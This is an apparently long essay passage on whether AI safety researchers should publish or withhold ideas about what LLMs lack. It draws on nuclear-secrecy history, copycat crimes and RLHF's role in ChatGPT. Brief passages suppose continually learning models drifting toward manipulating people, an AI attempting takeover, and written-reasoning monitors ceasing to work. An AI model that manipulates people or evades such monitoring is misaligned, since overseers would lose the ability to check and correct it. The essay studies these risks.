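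Byrnes answered that cached activations never flow back to lower layers. Whatever the model worked out in layer 90 is available to later tokens only above layer 90, so each new pass still has to build up its understanding from the bottom. Information from the top layer can reach the bottom one only through the written token. He considers written tokens just more textbook text, and claims that no text could explain eigenvectors, within a single pass, to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

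The notes can hold enough information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, but 1,000 tokens carry up to 17,000, and later passes can read them all. The difficulty is writing a note that a single pass can turn into something usable. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning could train the model to do this, using analogies suited to its own early layers, and to look for another explanation when one doesn't help. This might be very inefficient, but the human discovery of linear algebra was also very inefficient.

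Byrnes's claim looks too strong for routine work, because a model doesn't need to grasp the whole subject to write one useful token in a forward pass. Multiplying two matrices, for example, is a long series of small sums that a model could do by rote. Byrnes partly concedes this. He says an LLM could in principle emulate any computer step by step without understanding what the computer was doing, but that this isn't a realistic way to get serious work done. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can cut research into steps so small that none needs a deep grasp of the new concepts, which is hard to settle by argument.

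The evidence so far is limited. LLMs have learned some Kalamang from text supplied during use, and GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for games it had never seen. Both results suggest that LLMs can sometimes make sense of unfamiliar material. But a new language mostly has new names for familiar things, and the rules of a grid game are far simpler than linear algebra.

Byrnes supports his prediction with indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and LLMs are more likely to fail in private codebases unlike anything on the internet. Both facts fit his theory, but they also fit the ordinary explanation that any system improves with practice.

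When Byrnes wrote, nobody had run the experiment. A reader of a different LessWrong post suggested a version in which the model would get one general relativity textbook and then the sort of task a graduate research assistant handles. Either version would be expensive, because somebody would have to train a large model on filtered data, expecting it to fail.

The commenter also argued that even if LLMs could never learn linear algebra this way, they might still be able to automate AI research, because that field already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy improvements left to find. This reply matters more for safety. If it is correct, Byrnes could be right about what LLMs lack but still overestimate how much that protects anyone.

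### What Byrnes keeps back

In that post Byrnes diagnosed the problem without proposing a solution. A commenter then suggested a way around it, in which the model would learn something in its context window, generate training data from what it learned, and update its weights by training on that data. Byrnes replied that such a system might or might not exist but was outside the scope of the post. The commenter, not Byrnes, then mentioned a limit to how far they wanted to go in "brainstorming capabilities improvements", although they had already outlined one.

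Another commenter pointed to work that the company Sakana AI published, with code, in February 2026. Sakana trained a separate network to read a document and produce a small adjustment to an LLM's weights, without the usual slow training. Byrnes called the idea cool but said it wasn't what he meant by real continual learning. Even so, a reader looking for a remedy would have learned more from the comments than from Byrnes.

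He did make one general prediction about the remedy. He expects somebody to eventually achieve continual learning with a proper learning algorithm that changes weights, not with longer contexts. This is barely level 4, since "Keep updating the weights during use" would cover it.

Twice in the comments he broke off without saying why. He wouldn't go into detail about his doubts that a network with an enormous working memory could do the job, and he left a dispute about whether LLMs could improve by training on their own output with the words "Time will tell!" He may have been protecting something, or he may just have been tired of arguing.

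In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, he recalls telling other safety researchers that he won't discuss some aspects of how AGI will be built, because all his opinions are "either wrong or infohazards". They protest that his answers would help them do good safety research. He thinks they should work on something else until an AI researcher publishes the answer, which he considers bound to happen eventually.

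Byrnes explained the reasoning in a comment on another post. When he has an interesting idea about AI, he asks whether people would have to discover it while building AGI. If they would, he keeps quiet, because somebody else will publish it eventually and he can discuss it freely then. He decides case by case and finds this stressful, since he will never know if he decided correctly. The rule makes him most secretive about ideas that are essential to AGI.

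He also thinks an idea can be harmful before anyone has shown that it works on real systems at scale. He compares current AI to an aeroplane, and the AI he expects to replace it to a rocket that nobody has invented yet. The first rocket parts won't improve an aeroplane or fly by themselves, but they are still progress towards a rocket. He thinks the most hazardous AI work in the world is obscure theoretical neuroscience of this kind, whose models do nothing very impressive.

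Byrnes's silence is easier to interpret given his concession, in the same comment, that somebody has already proposed the next breakthrough, whatever it turns out to be. It hasn't caught on because nobody has made it work well yet, or because most people find it implausible or confusing. A random person who names the right answer probably does no harm, since random people make such claims all the time and nobody listens, but a leading researcher who names it in a conference keynote might do a lot of harm.

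If that is right, Byrnes is mostly declining to say which of many published ideas is correct, rather than withholding an idea that nobody else has had. The risk of telling people is closer to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and its size depends on how many capable people would trust Byrnes's judgment.

His private views go well beyond level 3. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he bases his estimate that AGI could run on a gaming graphics card largely on his opinions about "exactly what computations the human brain is doing". But he also writes there that nobody knows how the cortex works. It contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and there are dozens of contradictory theories about what those layers do. He argues that a correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that could do everything a real cortex does. So he doesn't claim to have the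 whole algorithm, though he may believe he has some pieces of it.

Byrnes publishes freely about a different part of the brain. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and acquires knowledge during life, such as how to play chess, and a steering subsystem, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus and supplies innate drives, such as the enjoyment of praise. In early 2026, he told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he had spent much of the previous year on how the brain's reward system produces social instincts, such as wanting to impress people. He hopes that something similar could keep a future AGI from being ruthless.

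The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has taken up this division in the magazine *Asterisk* and on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, so a safety researcher's idea can reach a large technical audience if someone well connected likes it. But reaching that audience may not change what a company builds. The division alone gives an engineer very little guidance on how to build the learning part, which, like LeCun's configurator, has a name and a function but no mechanism.

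### Other disclosures and their public counterparts

Thane Ruthenis's 2026 post was more specific than his general verdict on LLMs. He attributed AI progress to larger models, better data, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and, to a small extent, better algorithms. He thought developers couldn't increase model size much faster.

In the comments he explained that long-term strategy and keeping oneself on track depend partly on fuzzy skills that are hard to score. He suspects that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't teach those skills and may even be damaging them.

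Ruthenis also said that long tasks are hard because the AI must divide them into parts in a way it hasn't seen before and notice when it has started to drift. Successive LLMs have got better at Pokémon, apparently without specific training, but he wasn't impressed, because the subtasks are always the same and the game keeps a player from going backwards or wandering off completely.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another safety researcher, argued in a dialogue with his colleague Abram Demski that LLMs do not originate concepts the way children do. On its own, this claim is level 2, because it names a missing ability without explaining why it is missing.

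Some people worried about AI risk have instead published a whole list of what is missing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) with many co-authors, including Marcus. The paper scores AI systems on the range of mental abilities that psychologists measure in people. Such a list gives developers targets, as ARC did, so Hendrycks and his co-authors evidently didn't regard level 2 as dangerous.

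*Continual Learning*, a blog post about that paper, accepts that reliable long-term storage would be significant progress, but says a system that only stores its experiences isn't yet learning continually, because it must also refine its internal representations and adapt to a changing world. Byrnes makes almost the same distinction between keeping information and building knowledge, so that part of his diagnosis isn't rare.

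| Who | What they disclosed | Level | Closest public counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Frozen weights and a limited number of layers prevent an LLM from building up new concepts | 3 | Patel on the lack of continual learning; theorists on what a transformer can compute in one pass |
| Ruthenis | Training on checkable tasks neglects strategy and self-monitoring | 3 | Chollet and colleagues on AI reasoning working best where something can check the answer |
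| Benson-Tilsen | LLMs do not originate concepts as children do | 2 | Chollet on skill without the ability to acquire it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A scored list of missing abilities | 2 | Chollet's ARC tests |

Byrnes's diagnosis is the most detailed of these. He combined an already popular complaint about memory with a limit on depth that theorists knew about, which is more specific than the usual remark that LLMs can't learn on the job. But none of the four has published anything as useful to a builder as the working code LeCun's team released.

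Other ideas may be unpublished. One commenter was working on some thoughts about why LLMs won't lead to runaway progress, and asked Ruthenis how he felt about more posts of this kind because they feared that a fully worked-out version would do more harm than good.

### A track record that is hard to score

Somebody who understands why LLMs fail should be able to say in advance what they will fail at. In a reply to Ruthenis, Byrnes wrote that he has theory-driven beliefs about the limits of LLMs but struggles to turn them into concrete claims about what LLMs will never do in the real world, so he tends to pick extreme examples. One such example is growing a company to $1 billion a year without human help. Developers could make a great deal of progress without any LLM coming close to that.

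When Liron asked whether LLMs had got further than he expected, Byrnes said he had never had a strong view, but supposed that if he had been forced to guess, he would have been surprised by how much they can now do. He also said that he probably knew quite a bit less than Liron about recent progress and hadn't got round to installing a coding agent. His answer gives us no dated predictions to check.

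Byrnes can explain why LLMs succeed at some tasks that seem to require learning. An eight-hour programming task seems to require it because a person has to get to know unfamiliar code. Byrnes replies that an LLM has seen at least two billion lines of code, which would take a person a century to read day and night, and that anyone who had read that much could do the task by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but he offered this explanation after LLMs had succeeded, and it is hard to say which eight-hour task would have counted against it. The linear algebra experiment is a better test because he has committed to a prediction.

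Ruthenis has made predictions with dates, but most are still open. The useful tools he forecast in March 2025 have arrived, but it is too early to check the rest. In 2026 he guessed that the current approach would need about five more years, or longer, before it could threaten human extinction, and that if an AI attempted a takeover before then, the result would be a disaster that left survivors. Nobody can fully check that guess before 2031.

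A commenter pointed Ruthenis to a mathematical result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which may already show some of the strategic skill he says LLMs lack. He can answer that a mathematical problem gives the agents clearer feedback than a business or a war does. That would preserve his position but narrow his claim about which kinds of strategy LLMs can't carry out.

This record doesn't refute either man, since their main claims concern what LLMs will never do. It also gives an outsider little reason to assign a high p, the chance that a diagnosis is right, to any diagnosis they haven't published. A forecaster who had correctly named the next three things LLMs would fail at would deserve much more trust.

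### From better judgment about danger to better ideas

Another argument for taking the withheld ideas seriously, which doesn't depend on forecasts, is that people who judge the danger of AGI correctly must also understand minds better, and so have better ideas about how to build one.

The argument goes wrong when it infers a poorer understanding of minds from disagreement about the danger, because people can disagree for other reasons. An executive may agree that AGI could kill everyone and build it anyway, because she expects a less careful rival to build it if she doesn't. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ruthenis himself explains the companies' behaviour by their incentives. He thinks a company will bend or discard any safety policy that seriously conflicts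 with its power or its ability to advance AI. If he is right, the companies' engineers may understand minds as well as he does.

Other disputes are about alignment, especially whether a trained system will end up with the goals its makers intended. Someone can be right that it won't and still have no idea how to make the system learn faster.

The best evidence against inferring insight into minds from good judgment about danger is Byrnes's own guess that over 95% of people in AI safety see LLMs as the path to superintelligence. Those people agree with many developers about how AGI will be built but disagree about whether it will be safe. If good judgment about danger did bring insight into minds, most of the people with that insight would think Byrnes is wrong about LLMs.

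Some correlation is still plausible, because clear thinking about one aspect of AI ought to help with another. But a weak correlation changes very little. Suppose one researcher in five has unusually good ideas about building AI, and 60% of those researchers judge the danger correctly, compared with 50% of the rest. Learning that a researcher judged the danger correctly then raises the chance that they have such ideas from 20% to 23%.

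The inference fits Byrnes better than it fits most safety researchers, because his fear of AGI comes partly from his theory of the brain. He thinks LLMs get their abilities mainly by imitating people, while brains get theirs from reinforcement learning and planning, and he expects an AI that works like a brain in this respect to be ruthless unless somebody works out how to prevent it. But if the theory is his reason for believing in the danger, he can't also use the danger as evidence that the theory is right.

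### "Someone would already have found it"

Byrnes believes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that LLMs lack. The obvious objection is that somebody would have found it by now, given how much money AI is worth. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap they could have made years earlier, but he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. A problem can also resist a lot of effort and still have an elegant solution. Researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework, and the Riemann Hypothesis is still unproved despite a $1 million prize.

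His main evidence is the human brain, which shows that a learning algorithm able to invent farming and rocket ships exists. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, so he thinks the algorithm is fairly simple.

However, the genome sets a looser limit than it might seem. It has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each. If only 1% of that described how the brain learns, it would still be 7.5 megabytes, enough for thousands of pages of computer code. The brain is proof that the algorithm is possible, but not that a small group could discover it soon.

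Byrnes's examples also have different implications for secrecy. Hardly anyone was working on wheels for suitcases, so an outsider could easily have had the idea first, and one sentence would have given it away. Many mathematicians have worked on the Riemann Hypothesis, and an outsider who thinks he has proved it is almost certainly mistaken. The search for the brain's algorithm looks much more like the second case, since Byrnes says people have spent decades and billions of dollars on it. In his reply, he explains how the algorithm could exist and remain undiscovered, but he gives no reason to think that he has discovered it himself.

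Suppose 1,000 people are looking for the decisive piece, exactly one of them has it, and Byrnes is ten times as likely to be that person as any of the others. His chance is then about 1%. If a published version had a 5% chance of persuading a capable team and would save that team five years, it would bring AGI forward by 0.9 days on average, only slightly more than the 0.7-day maximum for a twenty-first restatement. Byrnes presumably thinks his chance is much higher than 1%, and at 20% the same calculation gives 18 days.

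## What do past cases show about holding back details of a public idea?

The estimates so far rest on invented numbers. In a few real cases, though, someone withheld or published a detail of an idea that other people already had. For each case, we can ask what was already public, what that person withheld or added, what changed, and how anyone knows what would have happened otherwise.

### Fission and the number Joliot published

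By early 1939, physicists in many countries knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, there would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis and had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

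*Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history of the campaign, describes Szilard's plan. Authors would send papers to the journals as usual, to prove who came first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Enrico Fermi of Columbia University, who first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", agreed to hold back his group's results if the majority wanted that. The plan still needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing similar experiments.

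In March, Joliot's team published the finding that fission releases some neutrons. Fermi thought this left nothing to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and a chain reaction is possible only if there are enough of them. They disagreed about whether a detail is still worth withholding once the general idea is public, and the same question applies to details about the limits of LLMs.

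Joliot cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported a Washington group's work. In fact, that group had seen only a harmless side effect of fission, and a news release had wrongly equated it with the French discovery. So Joliot believed that more was public than really was. He also disliked secrecy on principle, needed money for research on nuclear power, and doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany. His team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April 1939. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

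The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. According to Weart, official research programmes followed in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

It is harder to say what would have happened if Joliot had agreed. Only Columbia was running a similar experiment at the time, so the two teams could have kept the number out of print for a while. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway when war broke out five months later. But German physicists already knew the question mattered and could have measured the number themselves.

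Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looking for lessons about AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her study, his secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation. It may have made little difference in the end, because that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace also questioned a historian of nuclear secrecy, who thought the campaign had modest success. He said that even in failing, it got physicists thinking about weapons and created their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds. Colleagues who were asked to keep quiet also learned from the request that the subject was important.

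A later episode described by Wellerstein shows that a document can have little effect by itself. By 1941, the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war. A British committee decided that America might manage it without great trouble and sent over a report, but the chairman of the American committee didn't share it. Nothing happened until a British emissary came to ask about the report and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who had the power to expand the research. According to Wellerstein, the emissary's visit did far more to start the Manhattan Project than the famous letter from Einstein and Szilard to President Roosevelt.

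### Graphite: the measurement that stayed secret

Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they are more likely to split uranium. The practical choices were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. A moderator must also absorb very few neutrons, or the chain reaction dies out.

Graphite usually contains traces of boron, and a boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom. Five boron atoms per million carbon atoms are enough to double the absorption, so graphite that is more than 99.9% pure can still be useless for a reactor.

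In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very small. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked him to. Everybody in the field knew about chain reactions, and the Germans were already considering carbon as a moderator, so the secret was only the measured value.

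Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured the same thing in Germany in January 1941. They packed Siemens graphite bricks into a sphere around a source of neutrons and found that the neutrons' diffusion length, a measure of how far they travel before something absorbs them, was about 36 centimetres. Physicists convert that distance into absorption per atom with the formula

absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × S × L²)

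where N is the number of atoms in a given volume, S is how readily each atom scatters neutrons, and L is the diffusion length. Bothe got 9.2 millibarns, a millibarn being a tiny unit of area that expresses how likely an atom is to absorb a neutron. To separate the carbon from its impurities, he burned some of the graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for 1.7 millibarns. That left 7.5 for carbon itself, with an uncertainty of 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, and Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable.

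Bothe was right that this graphite was inadequate (level 2 on the scale of detail) but wrong about why (level 3). Much of the boron had escaped as vapour when the graphite burned, so it was missing from the ash, and he attributed the boron's neutron absorption to the carbon. The mistake matters because purer graphite would solve the problem if boron absorbed the neutrons, but not if carbon did.

Weart thought that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans gave up on carbon after their measurement and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. If they had seen Fermi's value, they might have looked for a mistake in their own.

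Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They point out that Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, found the boron only a few months after Bothe's experiment. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that the graphite had contained boron but thought purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce.

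The Americans got their remedy partly by luck. A Pennsylvania oil company happened to produce coke, the raw material for graphite, with unusually little boron in it. The War Production Board then commandeered the capacity of the largest manufacturer. Staff raised the furnace temperature from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C and even washed the workers' clothes in boron-free soap. Park and colleagues recalculated the absorption of the wartime graphites with modern data:

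| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million by mass) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Graphite from the Pennsylvania coke, before extra heating | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Bothe's Siemens graphite | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Germany had relied on American petroleum coke for its best graphite, but those imports stopped in January 1940, before Fermi had a value to withhold. The German steel industry was also short of coke. Park and colleagues think the army made a rational decision with the materials it had.

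Fermi's value was also partly a fluke. He got 3.0 millibarns in 1940, but repeating the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Both sides had used a scattering figure that was about a fifth too low, although Cambridge already had a much better measurement. Publishing Fermi's value would have given the Germans a reason to doubt Bothe's, but not an undisputed fact.

Heisenberg, who led much of the German work, later blamed Bothe for leaving air between the bricks. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1% air would have more than doubled the absorption, which doesn't fit Bothe's data. Their case is weaker on what Germany might have done with earlier encouragement. In 1947, a Siemens manager claimed the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he meant graphite purified by heating, which doesn't remove boron, but too few of the company's records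 survive to settle it. The secret probably made less difference than Weart thought. It could have delayed the correct diagnosis by some months, but it didn't create the shortage of pure coke.

That spring, Louis Turner of Princeton also sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could fission too. The element was plutonium, and Weart calls the paper a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publishing it. A few weeks later, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

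Other scientists protested, and a committee under Gregory Breit soon began to screen American papers on fission before publication. The committee needed only a few editors to cooperate, since nearly all important American physics papers went to the same journal. AI research would be harder to screen because anyone can post an idea on a forum.

### Tylenol and the imitators

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had poisoned. Nonlinear's guide cites the case as a warning about publicity, from which potential imitators learned that the method could work, even though they learned no science.

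Time magazine reported that authorities counted 270 incidents of product tampering in the following month. The figure is limited evidence because the incidents ranged from pins in Halloween sweets to poisoned medicine, and it comes without a count for an ordinary month. *Product Tampering*, an encyclopedia entry, also attributes a wave of attacks to the publicity, but adds that many were fake or staged, often by people who wanted attention.

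Publicity can also raise the number of recorded incidents by changing what people notice and report. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* studied patients who had switched to a generic medicine. Reports of side effects to the monitoring centre rose from about 7 a month before any media coverage to an average of about 236 a month after television covered the drug. The medicine had not changed, but people may have felt worse because they expected to, or may have reported complaints they would otherwise have ignored. Some of the 270 tampering incidents could likewise be things nobody would have reported a month earlier.

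Research on imitation in general is not much more conclusive. *Evolution and study of a copycat effect in intimate partner homicides* says that empirical work on copycat crime is scarce and that whether the effect exists is disputed in most cases. *When severe violence becomes a script* cites one study that found mass killings clustered in time, as contagion would predict, and another that found no clustering beyond chance.

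In surveys of prisoners cited in the same review, a minority say they attempted a crime they had seen depicted, and they usually copied the technique. Copying appears to be more common in crimes such as theft, where the media can supply usable instructions, than in violence, where few people have the motive. AI developers already have a very strong motive. If they resemble the thieves in this respect, a usable method should affect them more than another reminder that LLMs are limited.

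Some of the 270 incidents after the Tylenol deaths were probably imitations, but nobody can say how many would have happened anyway. The publicity also did some good, because American regulators responded by requiring tamper-resistant seals on over-the-counter drugs.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers people prefer. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF as safety research from 2017 to 2020. ChatGPT was trained with RLHF and became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

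Critics therefore accuse him of speeding up the race to AGI. Reinforcement learning was public long before his work, and GPT-3, the language model that ChatGPT's developers started from, was public well before ChatGPT. RLHF added a working method, level 5 on the scale, and its developers published it.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended that research. He thought RLHF contributed little to the companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought that as RLHF became more important, other people would have become more likely to develop it. He expected safety research in general to account for a small part of AI progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up that progress.

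In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make this an increase of 2% to 5%. A defender of the post replied that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, the defender thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

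The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying the defender's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. The critic raised his view of ChatGPT's impact by half after it was estimated to have reached 100 million monthly users in two months, which would raise the top of the range to about 15 weeks. The calculation leaves out the small chance he saw that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

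These figures are for the whole of ChatGPT. To estimate the safety researchers' effect, one also has to know how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, and how much later the companies would have had RLHF or something as good without those researchers.

On the first point, people compared two earlier OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning. The defender considered the improvement modest. Another commenter had been unimpressed by the older model's conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on its first day. But the two davinci models may have differed in other ways, including their training data, and ChatGPT was also free and easy to use.

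A few weeks later, Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved badly. One commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method instead of RLHF. The critic took this as a natural experiment, in which the next best method had produced something he considered commercially useless. This is a good argument if the commentator's guess is right.

The defender thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have developed RLHF or an equally good method anyway. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if somebody had persuaded him that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling chatbots. That reply widens the question to what safety researchers did as a group, and their combined restraint could have mattered more than one researcher's.

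Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Someone replied that speeding up even an inevitable development matters, and that the harm must then be weighed against the benefits. None of these estimates comes from a controlled comparison, but even the defender, who was trying to show that the effect was small, conceded that the work brought forward ChatGPT's release by about a week or more.

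### AutoGPT and a published safety test

In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks, described safety tests by the group ARC Evals (unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles). AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 pursue a goal by giving itself one task after another, became popular soon afterwards. In an online discussion about whether people should stop capability research, a commenter suggested that AutoGPT's developers might have got the idea from the system card.

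The same commenter thought the tests probably made no more than a few weeks' difference, because others, including the makers of the software library LangChain, were already building similar things. The commenter also thought the benefits of the testing looked strong.

If the suggestion is right, a safety test accidentally supplied part of a remedy. Testing whether a model can act on its own requires giving it the means to do so, and other people can learn how from a description of the test. But the evidence is one commenter's guess about what AutoGPT's developers had read, and running a chatbot in a loop is a fairly obvious idea. If the test did bring AutoGPT forward by a few weeks, it should have brought AGI forward by even less.

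### Diagnoses, remedies and measured constants

One more statement that LLMs lack memory or a world model most resembles the Tylenol publicity. The idea was already available, and the publicity could only make more people think of it. Bothe's error and Hanle's correction resemble an argument about level 3, because both men knew the graphite absorbed too many neutrons but disagreed about why. Hanle's explanation was correct, but it didn't get Germany a reactor. A correct account of why LLMs fail might also not help a company that doesn't know how to replace them.

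Turner's plutonium paper resembles an untested remedy, while RLHF is a tested remedy and AutoGPT a minor one. Joliot's number falls somewhere in between. Nobody could learn from it how to build anything, but it turned a speculation into something that scientists thought worth reporting to their governments. The nearest equivalent for LLMs would be an experiment showing that a particular missing mechanism makes a large difference. A safety researcher has more reason to hesitate over publishing such an experiment than over publishing an essay.

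The fission cases may make disclosure look safer than it would be for AGI. Germany couldn't have used Fermi's value without tons of pure graphite. If Byrnes is right that AGI could run on a gaming graphics card, a developer who learned the missing idea wouldn't need anything so hard to obtain.

In another respect, past cases make publishing the limits of LLMs look more dangerous than it is. A physicist who read a published value for carbon's absorption could check it with enough graphite and a source of neutrons, and could use it without caring what led Fermi to measure it. A colleague had also calculated how much absorption a reactor could tolerate. Nobody has a comparable threshold for intelligence. A developer who reads that LLMs can't build up new concepts has to follow the argument, believe it, and pay for something like Byrnes's linear algebra experiment. If the model failed, people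 could still disagree about the reason. A theory of intelligence should therefore persuade fewer readers than a measured constant does, and its author has much less reason to be sure that it is true.

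## What does silence cost, and how much can be said safely?

If most developers would ignore a new theory of what LLMs lack, a researcher who withholds one prevents little harm. Her silence may also cause harm, because others working on safety could have used the theory. How much they lose depends on which parts she withholds.

### Predictions and theories that nobody can check

Suppose a safety researcher believes in 2026 that written notes will never let an LLM grow into a job the way an employee does over a year, but she doesn't say so. In 2028 AI agents are still failing at this, and she says she saw it coming. Nobody can tell whether she did, or how many other predictions she had dropped by then. Her colleagues needed the forecast in 2026, when they were deciding how much work to put into LLMs and how much into whatever might replace them. If she had shared it then, they could also have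 asked her what result would change her mind.

Her theory may be wrong, and she is badly placed to find that out alone. Batch normalisation is a trick that makes neural networks easier to train. In 2015 its inventors thought it helped by steadying the inputs each layer receives, but three years later other researchers tested this explanation and found that it had little to do with the benefit. They could test it only because it was public. Someone with a private theory can still test it herself, but she will tend to choose the tests she expects it to pass.

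Fear of causing harm can also stop people from learning. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* originally argued for caution, but the writer later added a note retracting much of it. The writer had been too new to the field to judge which research was dangerous, and had made slower progress because they were determined never to advance capabilities, even indirectly. Neel Nanda, an established safety researcher, had objected that beginners' ideas are usually wrong, that they improve by being wrong repeatedly, and that this kind of worry drives some of them away. The writer replied that nobody can undo a harmful publication. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can undo most internet comments either, so the likely size of the harm matters too.

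### Which safety methods will still work?

Because an LLM's weights stay fixed after release, people use the same model that the developers tested. Continual learning would change that, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* examines the consequences. A model that has spent months on a job will have memories that testers could not easily reproduce before release. A developer may leave dangerous material out of the training data, but a model that keeps learning could pick it up later. Its values might also drift. For example, a sales job could teach it to manipulate people, and copies that share a memory could pass on what they learned.

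According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), further training can weaken an LLM's safety training even when the new data is harmless. The conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns more generally that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume that the model doesn't change.

Researchers could work all this out from the name of one missing ability, but other questions need more detail. Tests that look only at behaviour should run on almost any AI, whereas monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the successor reasons in writing. If a researcher expects that it won't and says nothing, her colleagues will keep improving a method she thinks will become useless.

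### What officials hear

In August 2025, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), one of his reasons was that those narratives had assumed a single leading model would take off rapidly towards AGI, whereas several companies were competing closely. A safety-motivated skeptic would find little comfort in this, because if LLMs were never going to take off, we learn very little from the fact that they haven't about what a different algorithm might do.

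LeCun also says that LLMs are not enough, but he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). An official who learns about the limits of LLMs mainly from him may conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

Officials hear from worried insiders. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes a hearing where former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified. One of them, Jacob Coxon, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. But they were warning about reckless companies and loss of control, not about what LLMs lack. An official could hear both LeCun and Coxon without realising that someone might partly agree with both.

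A skeptic can correct this without giving technical detail by saying that LLMs may fall short of AGI and that AGI may still be dangerous when it comes. But officials might remember only the first point and relax, and that risk was one of Ruthenis's reasons for hesitating.

### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano wanted ARC Evals, the group whose safety tests may have inspired AutoGPT, to publish more, and the group asked him to explain why. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues that sharing information about what existing AI systems can and can't do lowers risk on balance, even if it attracts investment. He meant test tasks, results, descriptions of LLM agents' strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results.

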